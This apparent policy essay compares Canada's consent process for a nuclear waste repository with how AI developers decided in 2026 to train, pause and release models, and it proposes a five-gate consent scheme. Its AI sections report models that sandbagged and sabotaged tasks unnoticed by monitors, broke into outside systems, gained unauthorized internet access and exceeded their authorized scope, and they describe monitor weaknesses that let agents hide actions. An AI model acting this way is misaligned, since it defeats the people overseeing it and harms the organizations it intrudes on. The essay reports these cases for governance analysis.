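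Two other parts of the bill matter for consent. The CNSC could let a company begin some construction before approving the whole project, provided the company could repair the damage if approval never came. Early work saves time but makes it harder to refuse approval later. Consultation with Indigenous governments would take place in fewer and earlier stages, giving them less chance to raise concerns about individual permits, according to Mondaq's *One Year, One Consultation, One Decision*. The government says the bill would change the federal process but not its standards.

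The repository's assessment began under the existing law, so the bill's transitional rules would determine whether the panel keeps it. Members of Parliament could still amend those rules. In early December, scientists were protesting against the bill on Parliament Hill (Meyer, 2026, *Scientists are protesting Carney’s Bill C-39. What is it?*).

### What listing does to each approval

Three federal ministers announced on 24 June that the repository and two northern transport projects, the Mackenzie Valley Highway and the Grays Bay Road and Port, were candidates for listing. Listing would shift the regulatory question "from 'whether' the project should proceed to 'how' it will proceed", according to a release from the Minister of One Canadian Economy (2026).

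The *Building Canada Act* (2025) settles approval in advance in two steps. First, the cabinet adds the project to a schedule of the Act, with a description and a location. Second, the law treats every finding that an official would have to make before granting an approval as already made in the project's favour. For example, if a permit normally depends on whether damage to fish habitat is acceptable, the law treats the damage from a listed project as acceptable, and fisheries officials can influence only the permit's conditions.

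In the second step, a minister issues a single document that counts as all the approvals named in it. The NWMO would first have to do everything an applicant ordinarily does, such as filing studies and paying fees, because listing alone does not grant an approval. The minister must consult the ministers who would normally decide and attach conditions of a kind that those ministers could have imposed. At least 30 days before issuing the document, the minister must publish the conditions, the studies and the advice from federal departments and, if the government rejected any of that advice, explain why.

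This method applies to the federal laws listed in a second schedule, including the Fisheries Act, the Species at Risk Act, the Canadian Navigable Waters Act and the law protecting migratory birds. The departments that administer these laws would lose the power to refuse a permit the repository needed.

That schedule also includes the Impact Assessment Act, which matters most for the repository. Normally, the cabinet would read the panel's report in about 2030 and decide whether to accept the harm it described. If the project were listed, the law would treat that question as already settled in the project's favour. The panel could still find serious harm, but its findings would affect only the conditions unless the cabinet took the project off the list, which it can do only until the minister issues the approval document.

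Listing would not by itself end the assessment. Under the Act, listed projects skip the planning phase, and the Agency is treated as having decided that an assessment is necessary. The repository had completed that phase by July, so this would change little. But the Act also lets the cabinet make regulations exempting a listed project from any provision of the laws on the second schedule. The cabinet could therefore excuse the repository from the review panel or other parts of the assessment, though the June announcement did not propose this.

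The Act also leaves unclear whether the minister would have to wait for the panel. The NWMO must have completed its own part of the process, but hearings are the panel's job. A promise to issue no approval document before the panel reports would remove this doubt.

The Building Canada Act is an awkward fit for a project this slow, because an approval document expires if the project has not substantially started within five years. If the minister issued one in 2027, it would lapse in 2032, a year before the NWMO expects to start construction, unless preparing the site counted as a substantial start. The terms could change before the cabinet decides, because Bill C-39, the *Building Canada Strong Act*, would also amend the Building Canada Act.

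### What the nuclear regulator could still refuse

The CNSC issues licences under the Nuclear Safety and Control Act, which is not on the second schedule. Listing would therefore leave the CNSC free to refuse a licence to prepare the site, or to build, operate or decommission the repository. The Government of Canada's *Canada Initiates Process to List Major Projects under the Building Canada Act* (2026) confirms that listing does not replace the legal requirements on nuclear safety.

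The CNSC would gain a second way to stop the project. The minister could not issue the approval document, or change it or its conditions, until the CNSC had confirmed that doing so would not compromise health, safety, national security or Canada's international obligations.

The law doesn't fully protect the CNSC's licensing power. The cabinet can add laws to the second schedule of the Building Canada Act until mid-2030. The Act names 16 laws that can never be added, but the Nuclear Safety and Control Act isn't one of them. If the cabinet added it, nuclear licences could become part of the single document, although the minister would still need the CNSC's confirmation. Ministers have said they will leave nuclear licensing alone.

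The CNSC can also use either power only for a narrow set of reasons. It can refuse a repository for being unsafe, but it can't refuse a safe one because people don't want it. If the panel found that fear of contamination would end wild-rice harvesting near the site, the CNSC might have no ground for refusing a licence. The cabinet could refuse for that reason today, but listing would commit it not to do so.

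### The consultation that has to come first

Before listing a project, the cabinet must publish a notice in the Canada Gazette, the government's official journal, for 30 days. It must also consult the province and obtain its written consent if the project falls within exclusively provincial jurisdiction. Nuclear facilities are a federal matter, so Ontario probably has no veto over this listing.

The responsible minister must also consult Indigenous peoples whose constitutional rights the project may harm, and must consult them again before issuing the approval document. The second consultation must follow a process that allows "active and meaningful participation", and the minister must publish a report on it. The Act does not require their consent at either stage.

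The Act lists five factors that the cabinet may consider, including the interests of Indigenous peoples and a high likelihood that the project will succeed. *What You Need to Know About Bill C-5* (2025), a legal brief by West Coast Environmental Law, points out that the cabinet doesn't have to consider any of them. So if a nation showed that the repository was against its interests, that would not prove that listing it was unlawful.

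The timing of consultation is another difficulty. Ministers are asking nations about a listing now, but the NWMO expects its studies of how the repository could affect those nations to take until 2028. *Building Canada Act*, a legal article in Energy Regulation Quarterly, suggests that the government may be able to meet its obligations on short timelines only if it starts with projects that all affected Indigenous peoples already support. The repository isn't such a project, since the Treaty #3 chiefs oppose it.

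The government published its notice in September and set a deadline of 26 October for comments (Rinne, *Feds publish notice to list nuclear waste project under Building Canada Act*, 2026). On 31 October a second notice extended the deadline to 15 January 2027 (Melgund Recreation, *Ottawa Extends Public Consultation on Nuclear Waste Project Designation*, 2026). Ministers had hoped for a decision in the fall of 2026, but deciding before the new deadline would make the extension pointless.

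### The arguments for and against deciding early

The government mainly argues that Canada needs a permanent place for its used nuclear fuel and has already spent decades planning for one. Ministers also presented the repository as support for existing nuclear plants and for building new ones. They expect listing to coordinate permits, make timelines more predictable and lower the risk of delay. The Government of Canada's page *Deep Geological Repository* emphasizes that the hosts are informed and willing and that Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation is running its own approval process alongside the federal one.

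This argument is partly persuasive, because the waste exists, the cabinet chose a repository as the national plan in 2007, and a long review that ended in refusal would leave the fuel at the reactors while the NWMO started again. But the cabinet approved a type of facility in 2007 without choosing a location. Listing would commit the government to the Revell site, which no cabinet has yet approved and no federal panel has examined.

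Early certainty is also less necessary here than for most projects. The Act's supporters emphasize investor confidence, but the law already requires the owners of the waste to pay for the repository. Murray (2026) noted in *Arctic roads, nuclear repository first to be designated as national interest projects* that construction is years away. The government's June backgrounder contains no estimate of how much time listing would save.

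Lloyd expected that listing would "very likely" end the full impact assessment. At best, she argued, the rest of the process would be "simply adding details to a done deal", according to We the Nuclear Free North. The Act's text supports the second claim better than the first. The cabinet would have to make a further decision to end the assessment, but listing alone would prevent the assessment from leading to a refusal.

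The same alliance reported that the federal registry had received more than a thousand comments by June, most expressing concern about the project or opposition to it. Many of the writers presumably believed that the review could still stop the repository. If the cabinet lists the project, their comments will have helped reviewers decide how to build a repository they wanted rejected.

Under the June announcement, the northern projects would benefit from listing only after passing assessments under modern treaties, while the repository would get "immediate, upfront confidence" that key approvals would follow. Treaty #3 set up no comparable assessment process, so the Act doesn't require ministers to wait.

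The government could still wait until the panel has reported and Wabigoon Lake has decided, and then use the Act to speed up the remaining permits. The cabinet can list projects until mid-2030 and the NWMO expects hearings in 2029, so this schedule would leave little room for delay. But it would give northwestern Ontario roughly the same protection that the northern projects have. It would also keep most of the benefit of coordinated permits, which the NWMO won't need until it is ready to build.

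### Changes to the project after the hosts agreed

The government says the repository will hold all the fuel that Canada's existing reactors will ever produce, which the NWMO puts at 5.9 million bundles. Rinne's article refers to fuel from "existing and future" reactors. Ignace's hosting agreement falls between the two, because it also allows fuel from some small modular reactors.

The difference could become large. The federal Nuclear Energy Strategy, published in June 2026, aims for ten new large reactors. Canada's present reactors, which number fewer than 20, produce about 90,000 used fuel bundles a year, or roughly 5,000 each. Ten more reactors operating at that rate for 60 years would add about three million bundles, increasing the current plan's total by about half. This is a rough illustration, since newer designs might produce different amounts.

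Ignace's contract does not require new consent for fuel from later reactors, so the township would have to rely on the NWMO's public promise to seek the hosts' approval for a larger inventory.

Wabigoon Lake is in a stronger position because it has not given its final approval. It could limit its approval to a stated type and amount of fuel, whatever its contract provides. The contract is confidential, so the public does not know whether it gives Wabigoon Lake a veto over changes made after that approval.

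Listing would add another way to enlarge the project, because the cabinet can amend a listed project's description by order. It would have to consult the Indigenous peoples whose rights might be affected, but the 30-day public notice applies only when it first lists a project. Neighbours might therefore not learn of an amendment until the order appeared in the Gazette. The NWMO would still need any necessary licence from the CNSC.

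The NWMO is also looking for a host for a second repository. The federal government gave it this task in 2023, when the government accepted a national strategy for intermediate-level waste and for high-level waste that isn't used fuel. Ignace and Wabigoon Lake agreed to a particular project in 2024, so their decisions should not commit them to another. If the NWMO wanted to build the second repository near Revell, it would have to ask them again under its own principle of seeking willing hosts.

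A second repository could make the first agreement easier to keep, because fuel from new reactors would have somewhere else to go. But if the NWMO can't find another host, it will have a strong reason to expand at Revell, where the tunnels and packaging plant will already be in place and the township has promised its support.

### The exits that remain

As of early December 2026, the repository was not listed, so every exit in the middle columns of the table below was still available. Listing it would weaken the federal exits most, except for the CNSC's.

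| Who holds it | What they can still do | Legal force | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignace | Nothing, since it declared itself willing in July 2024 | Its contract obliges it to support the project | None |
| Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation | Refuse approval under its own process | Anishinaabe law and a confidential contract with the NWMO | Contract unchanged, but ministers could grant federal approvals without the Nation's |
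| Eagle Lake and other Treaty #3 nations | Ask a court to cancel a decision made unfairly or without proper consultation | Constitutional duty to consult, with no veto | Adds decisions they could challenge, but removes the chance of persuading the cabinet to refuse after the review |
| Dryden, Melgund and other neighbours | Comment on the review and the listing | No power to refuse | Their comments could change conditions but would be much less likely to stop the project |
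| Federal cabinet | Refuse the project after the panel reports, in about 2030 | Impact Assessment Act | Settles the answer in advance, though the cabinet could remove the project from the list until the approval document is issued |
| Federal departments | Refuse permits, such as those for fish habitat or species at risk | The statute behind each permit | Leaves them only advice on conditions |
| CNSC | Refuse any of its licences | Nuclear Safety and Control Act | Keeps its licensing power and could also block the approval document on safety or security grounds |
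| Ontario | Refuse provincial permits | Provincial law | None, although the cabinet must consult the province before listing |
| NWMO | Abandon the site and look for another | Its contracts, and its legal duty to carry out the national plan | None |

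## Who authorizes a step up in AI capability in 2026

Several parties besides the NWMO can still stop the repository, but in the United States and the European Union, the company that builds an AI model decides whether to keep training it and when to release it. The largest developers have written rules for these decisions. In 2026 two of them, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, paused some of their training over safety, and each decided when to start again. Public authorities can demand information, and the EU can order a model off its market, but developers don't need their permission beforehand.

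### Capability thresholds and company frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or make a new decision. Developers usually make this promise in a safety framework, which they write and can rewrite themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. Each of these could lead to what OpenAI calls severe harm, which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

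OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. A model that reaches "High" would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" would create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

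OpenAI starts by testing the model, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that it has reached a threshold. It tests a version that rarely refuses requests, because a model that declined to help with an attack would look less capable than it is. Experts may then examine the model more closely. The company treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since someone may later find a way to get better results from the same model.

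The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and judges overall whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the group considers whether the safeguards are good enough to protect against people misusing the model and the model acting without authorization. It can recommend a release or ask for more testing, stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The company's leaders then make the final decision, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also explains, and a board committee oversees them. Outside experts take part if OpenAI decides that a model warrants it and suitable testers are available.

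These thresholds depend heavily on judgment, unlike a limit on fuel bundles. Whether a model can break into "many" well-protected systems depends on which systems the testers try, how hard they push the model, and how many successes count as "many". The developer decides all three and has a commercial interest in the result.

### The decision to release Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra on 3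 September, 27 days after the announcement.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

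This is fairly convincing evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI ran or commissioned the assessments itself, but it had little reason to give a Critical rating without cause, because the rating brought it delay, expense and scrutiny.

The release depended on a finding that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Here the company stood to benefit from the finding, and the evidence was more mixed. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with prohibited cyber tasks, it refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. About one attempt in 12 therefore got past Astra's own refusals, although other safeguards might have caught it. In a simulation based on an earlier incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

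Astra did worse than the earlier model, Sol, in one respect: it had more control over the reasoning it writes out as it works, which OpenAI partly relies on for monitoring. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform unnoticed and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also said Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The company released the model with extra monitoring and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

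Reasonable people could have accepted or refused these risks, and the framework contains no figure for how much risk is too much. OpenAI judged both how dangerous its model was and whether its precautions were good enough. The NWMO also writes its own safety case, but it can't issue itself a licence.

OpenAI also decided when its strictest rule applied. Under the 2025 framework, it was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model needs. On the same day, it announced the Critical rating and its finding that the safeguards were sufficient, so the public never saw a period in which the rule clearly required a halt. OpenAI had already begun applying its strictest security requirements to work on Astra on 7 August, and much of that work stayed paused until it met them.

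In 2025, OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still planning that update on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the cyber thresholds it had published in 2025.

Nobody outside the company had to agree to the release. In June, the president had ordered a system for the US government to examine powerful models before release, but it is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The European Commission had no power to approve or reject the model in advance. Outside testers had looked for ways around Astra's safeguards and could report what they found, but could not block the release.

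OpenAI released a second model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. The model is built to find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI at first gave it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### The pauses of 2026

The developers also stopped work several times. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

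The company used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. If an alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it oversees, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it rated Astra Critical.

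In September, a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it closed the several ways out that they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the details of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

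The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked, but the reviewers had no authority over the restart.

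OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back. The document describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Its models, too, had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests.

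| Company | What it stopped | How long the stop lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back in mid-November |
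| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |

In each case, the developer decided to stop and set the conditions for resuming. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Some of these organizations had borne the consequences of OpenAI's tests, but the company did not need their agreement to resume training.

Having the developer hold these exits has advantages. The developer sees the warning signs first and can stop a training run within minutes, while a public body would have to learn of the problem, understand it and issue an order. The pauses also cost OpenAI money and took research time, so they were not merely symbolic. But a company can use this kind of exit only when its own leaders are worried enough, and outsiders who are more worried have to persuade them.

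### How firm the promises are

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its main promise to pause training. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

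The company argued that pausing while less careful developers continued might not make anyone safer, because dangerous models would still be built and it would have less influence over them. Critics saw the change as evidence that voluntary limits give way under competition, and the publication Transformer covered it under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. A pledge to stop matters most in a close race, when a developer has the most to lose by stopping.

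Both arguments have some merit. Anthropic is probably right that one company's pause can't protect the public from that company's rivals. This is a good reason for rules that apply to every developer, but it also confirms that the public can't rely on one developer's promise. Anthropic's pauses that summer complicate the critics' account a little, because the company stopped some of its work though its old pledge no longer required it. But the pauses were partial and temporary, so they don't show that Anthropic would stop developing a model altogether.

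OpenAI's framework has its own exception for competition. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

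*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, raised a more basic problem. It found the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor about how tests and safeguards fit together, but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards would work. The Astra decision supports this criticism, since OpenAI could disclose a weakness in its monitoring and still find the safeguards sufficient.

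The NWMO also promised voluntarily to accept a refusal, but it made that promise to particular communities and later signed contracts with the hosts. The AI companies address their frameworks to the general public. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, no outside party had a contractual right to insist on the old terms.

### What public authorities can require

Some laws now make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. None of the measures below requires a developer to get a public body's permission before training or releasing a general-purpose model.

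| Measure | Status | What it asks of the largest developers | What authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, notify the Commission of powerful models, report serious incidents | Demand documents, test models, impose fines, restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents | Seek fines in court |
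| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Seek fines in court |
| US pre-release scrutiny | Ordered in June 2026 | Let the government examine models before release | Nothing, if a developer declines |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Adopt internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No formal means of enforcement |

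The EU has the strongest power. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of learning that a model meets the criteria for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission's approval. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

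A company can't easily ignore an order to leave a market that large. But the order would come after the Commission had gathered evidence, and by then many people might already be using the model. The order would also do little about harm during training, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before OpenAI had released the model involved.

California's law, which the governor signed in September 2025, gives the companies' own promises some legal force. A large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the developer can lawfully change the framework, even to drop a pledge to pause, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

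New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers have had to register with the state since November 2026. Registration identifies them to officials but does not let the state approve or reject each model.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in early December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Congress had several proposals, including one that would let the government order the shutdown of the most powerful systems.

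The White House accord of 29 September is closer to a company framework than to a law. Six technology companies promised to monitor their models during training and release, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. Outside auditors will also examine them, and an independent committee of each company's board will review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

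The companies have since agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and the oversight committee is to meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Outside audits could make it harder for a developer to overlook its own failures. But an auditor who found a model unsafe would report to the company's board, which could decide to continue.

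The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices by several AI companies. A company that publicly promised a safeguard but didn't provide it might be liable for deceiving its customers. That would encourage developers to keep their promises, but also to word them more vaguely.

A federal task force set up in October is considering mandatory incident reports and is due to make its recommendations around 1 February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, wants the government to be informed at each step of AI development while "not holding people back", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Officials would then get earlier warning than they had in 2026, but much like Dryden, they could only comment, not refuse.

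## A staged consent scheme for AI, tested against the Canadian record

Several proposals would let someone outside the AI companies refuse a step up in capability. Most would give that power to a government agency, and one would ban the most powerful systems until the public accepts them. None appears to draw on Canada's search for a repository site. The comparison below uses a scheme of five gates, points at which a developer would need outside agreement to continue. The scheme combines parts of existing proposals with rules from the Canadian search, and nobody has proposed it as policy.

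### Proposals for outside authorization

The simplest form of authorization is a licence. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Three years later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared the most capable models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests. An outside tester would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only if it found the risk from these dangers unacceptable.

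A later draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Numerical thresholds limit arbitrary refusals, but someone would still have to forecast the harm from an unreleased model.

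Other proposals put checks inside the development process. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that whenever a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause some work and other developers should then pause related work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project to build AI with general human-level abilities. Before each stage, the project would have to make the case that continuing was safe. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could reject the training of a new model. These plans come closest to staged consent, but only experts or developers would give that consent.

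The Statement on Superintelligence gives the public a larger part. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published it in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, to last until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The organizers complained in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies were going ahead without broad public consent. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that the organizers' polling found 64 per cent of people agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

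The statement doesn't define buy-in or specify who would measure it. Canada's Seaborn panel had the same difficulty with "broad public support" in 1998. The panel put the burden of proof on the developer, and the statement does too, since the ban would stay in place until someone showed that both conditions were met.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further by permanently outlawing superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The public would then have nothing to consent to unless a later Congress repealed the ban.

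In a letter of 28 July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees made a more modest request, that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days later. The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and their central request does not specify who would decide when to use the tools. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as control over when AI above a specified capability level is built in a given jurisdiction.

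*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing the growth of AI abilities so that safety work can keep up. Its reasons are that AI is speeding up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and pace, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei writes that "society must have a say" in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. But the three steps rely on companies and governments, and none is a public decision.

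On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They extend his June proposal, which covered the release of models, to what companies do before release. Developers would have to assess the risks when they begin training a leading model and when they begin using it internally. An authority could then stop training, internal use or release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one, and the authority could extend the wait. Amodei still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

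Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Congress might take up some of this in 2027, when Democrats will control both houses. The critics' main question is who would hold the power. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supported mandatory risk assessments but asked who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had planned for misbehaving AI but not for misbehaving officials. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported his view that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure.

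### A scheme with five gates

In Canada, the nuclear regulator can reject an unsafe repository, and the host communities could reject a safe one they did not want. An AI scheme could similarly divide the power to refuse between a safety regulator and a public assembly.

Parliament or Congress would give the regulator its powers by statute, so that a refusal would not depend on the developer's promise. The assembly would consist of perhaps 150 adults, chosen by lot to reflect the population, and would have a binding vote at two gates. The NWMO's study of 2002 to 2005 included discussions among people chosen to reflect the population, but they had no power to decide anything. The assembly would need a two-thirds majority to approve a step, and the law would set that threshold before anyone knew how a vote was likely to go. The threshold matters most when a vote is close, as in South Bruce,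 where 78 votes decided the referendum.

The table refers to a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| Gate | Evidence required | Who consents | What a refusal does | What becomes irreversible after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a large training run | Planned computing power, expected abilities, security for the weights, rules for stopping | Regulator | The developer can't begin the run but can revise its plan | Money spent, and some knowledge of the design |
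| Training past a stated threshold | Outside tests of the partly trained model, compared with the forecast | Regulator and assembly | Training stops, and the developer guards or deletes what it has | A more capable model exists, and someone could steal it |
| Internal use | 60 to 90 days of study, tests of whether the model exceeds its instructions, proof that isolation and monitoring work | Regulator | The model stays isolated, and only safety researchers can use it | Its contributions to later models, and harm from any agents that escape |
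| Limited release | Record of internal use, safeguards against misuse, list of recipients | Regulator, while operators of exposed systems can require one fixed delay | Nobody outside the company gets access | What the recipients learn and do with it |
| General release | Record of the limited release, independent audit, plan for withdrawal | Regulator and assembly | The limited release continues or ends | Wide dependence on the model, and loss of all control if the developer publishes the weights |

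The assembly votes before training passes the threshold because that step creates the new danger, and before general release because that step exposes everyone to it. If a model has found flaws in the software of hospitals, power grids or other exposed systems, their operators can delay a limited release while they repair the flaws, but they can't block it permanently.

Companies already apply similar checks themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that their safety policies commonly specify when to test a model, including during training, and when to halt development. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic is also trying out a wait, which it set at 14 days, before it uses a leading new model to improve the next one. Under the scheme, the developer would no longer decide whether to continue.

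Each approval would cover a stated amount of computing power and a stated range of test results. A model that did much better than forecast would go back to the previous gate. Ignace's hosting agreement has no such limit on used fuel, but a licence could include one from the start. For this to work, different testers would need to measure ability in the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements.

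A levy on all large developers would fund the assembly, and the amount would stay the same whatever its members decided. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Waste* credits Canada with talking openly to potential hosts about financial inducements. But the NWMO agreed to pay more for a yes than for a no, even if it then chose another site. An article on consent in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that compensation should not become coercive. An AI assembly would represent a whole country and have no town to compensate, so it would have less need for such payments. It would still need money for advisers who don't work for the developers.

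Some institutions would have to exist before the scheme could start. A commentary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, calling it "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The scheme's first gate would also be a formality until there were enough qualified evaluators to check a developer's plan.

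### Declining a danger that does not exist yet

When a Canadian community refuses the repository, the used fuel still exists, so the NWMO has to keep looking until another community agrees. A process that requires someone to agree eventually is a poor fit for AI, because nobody has to build the next model. If Canada's rules carried over unchanged, the public would mainly choose how a more capable system was introduced rather than whether to build it. Critics of the NWMO's early study similarly complained that people could discuss the waste but not whether to keep producing it.

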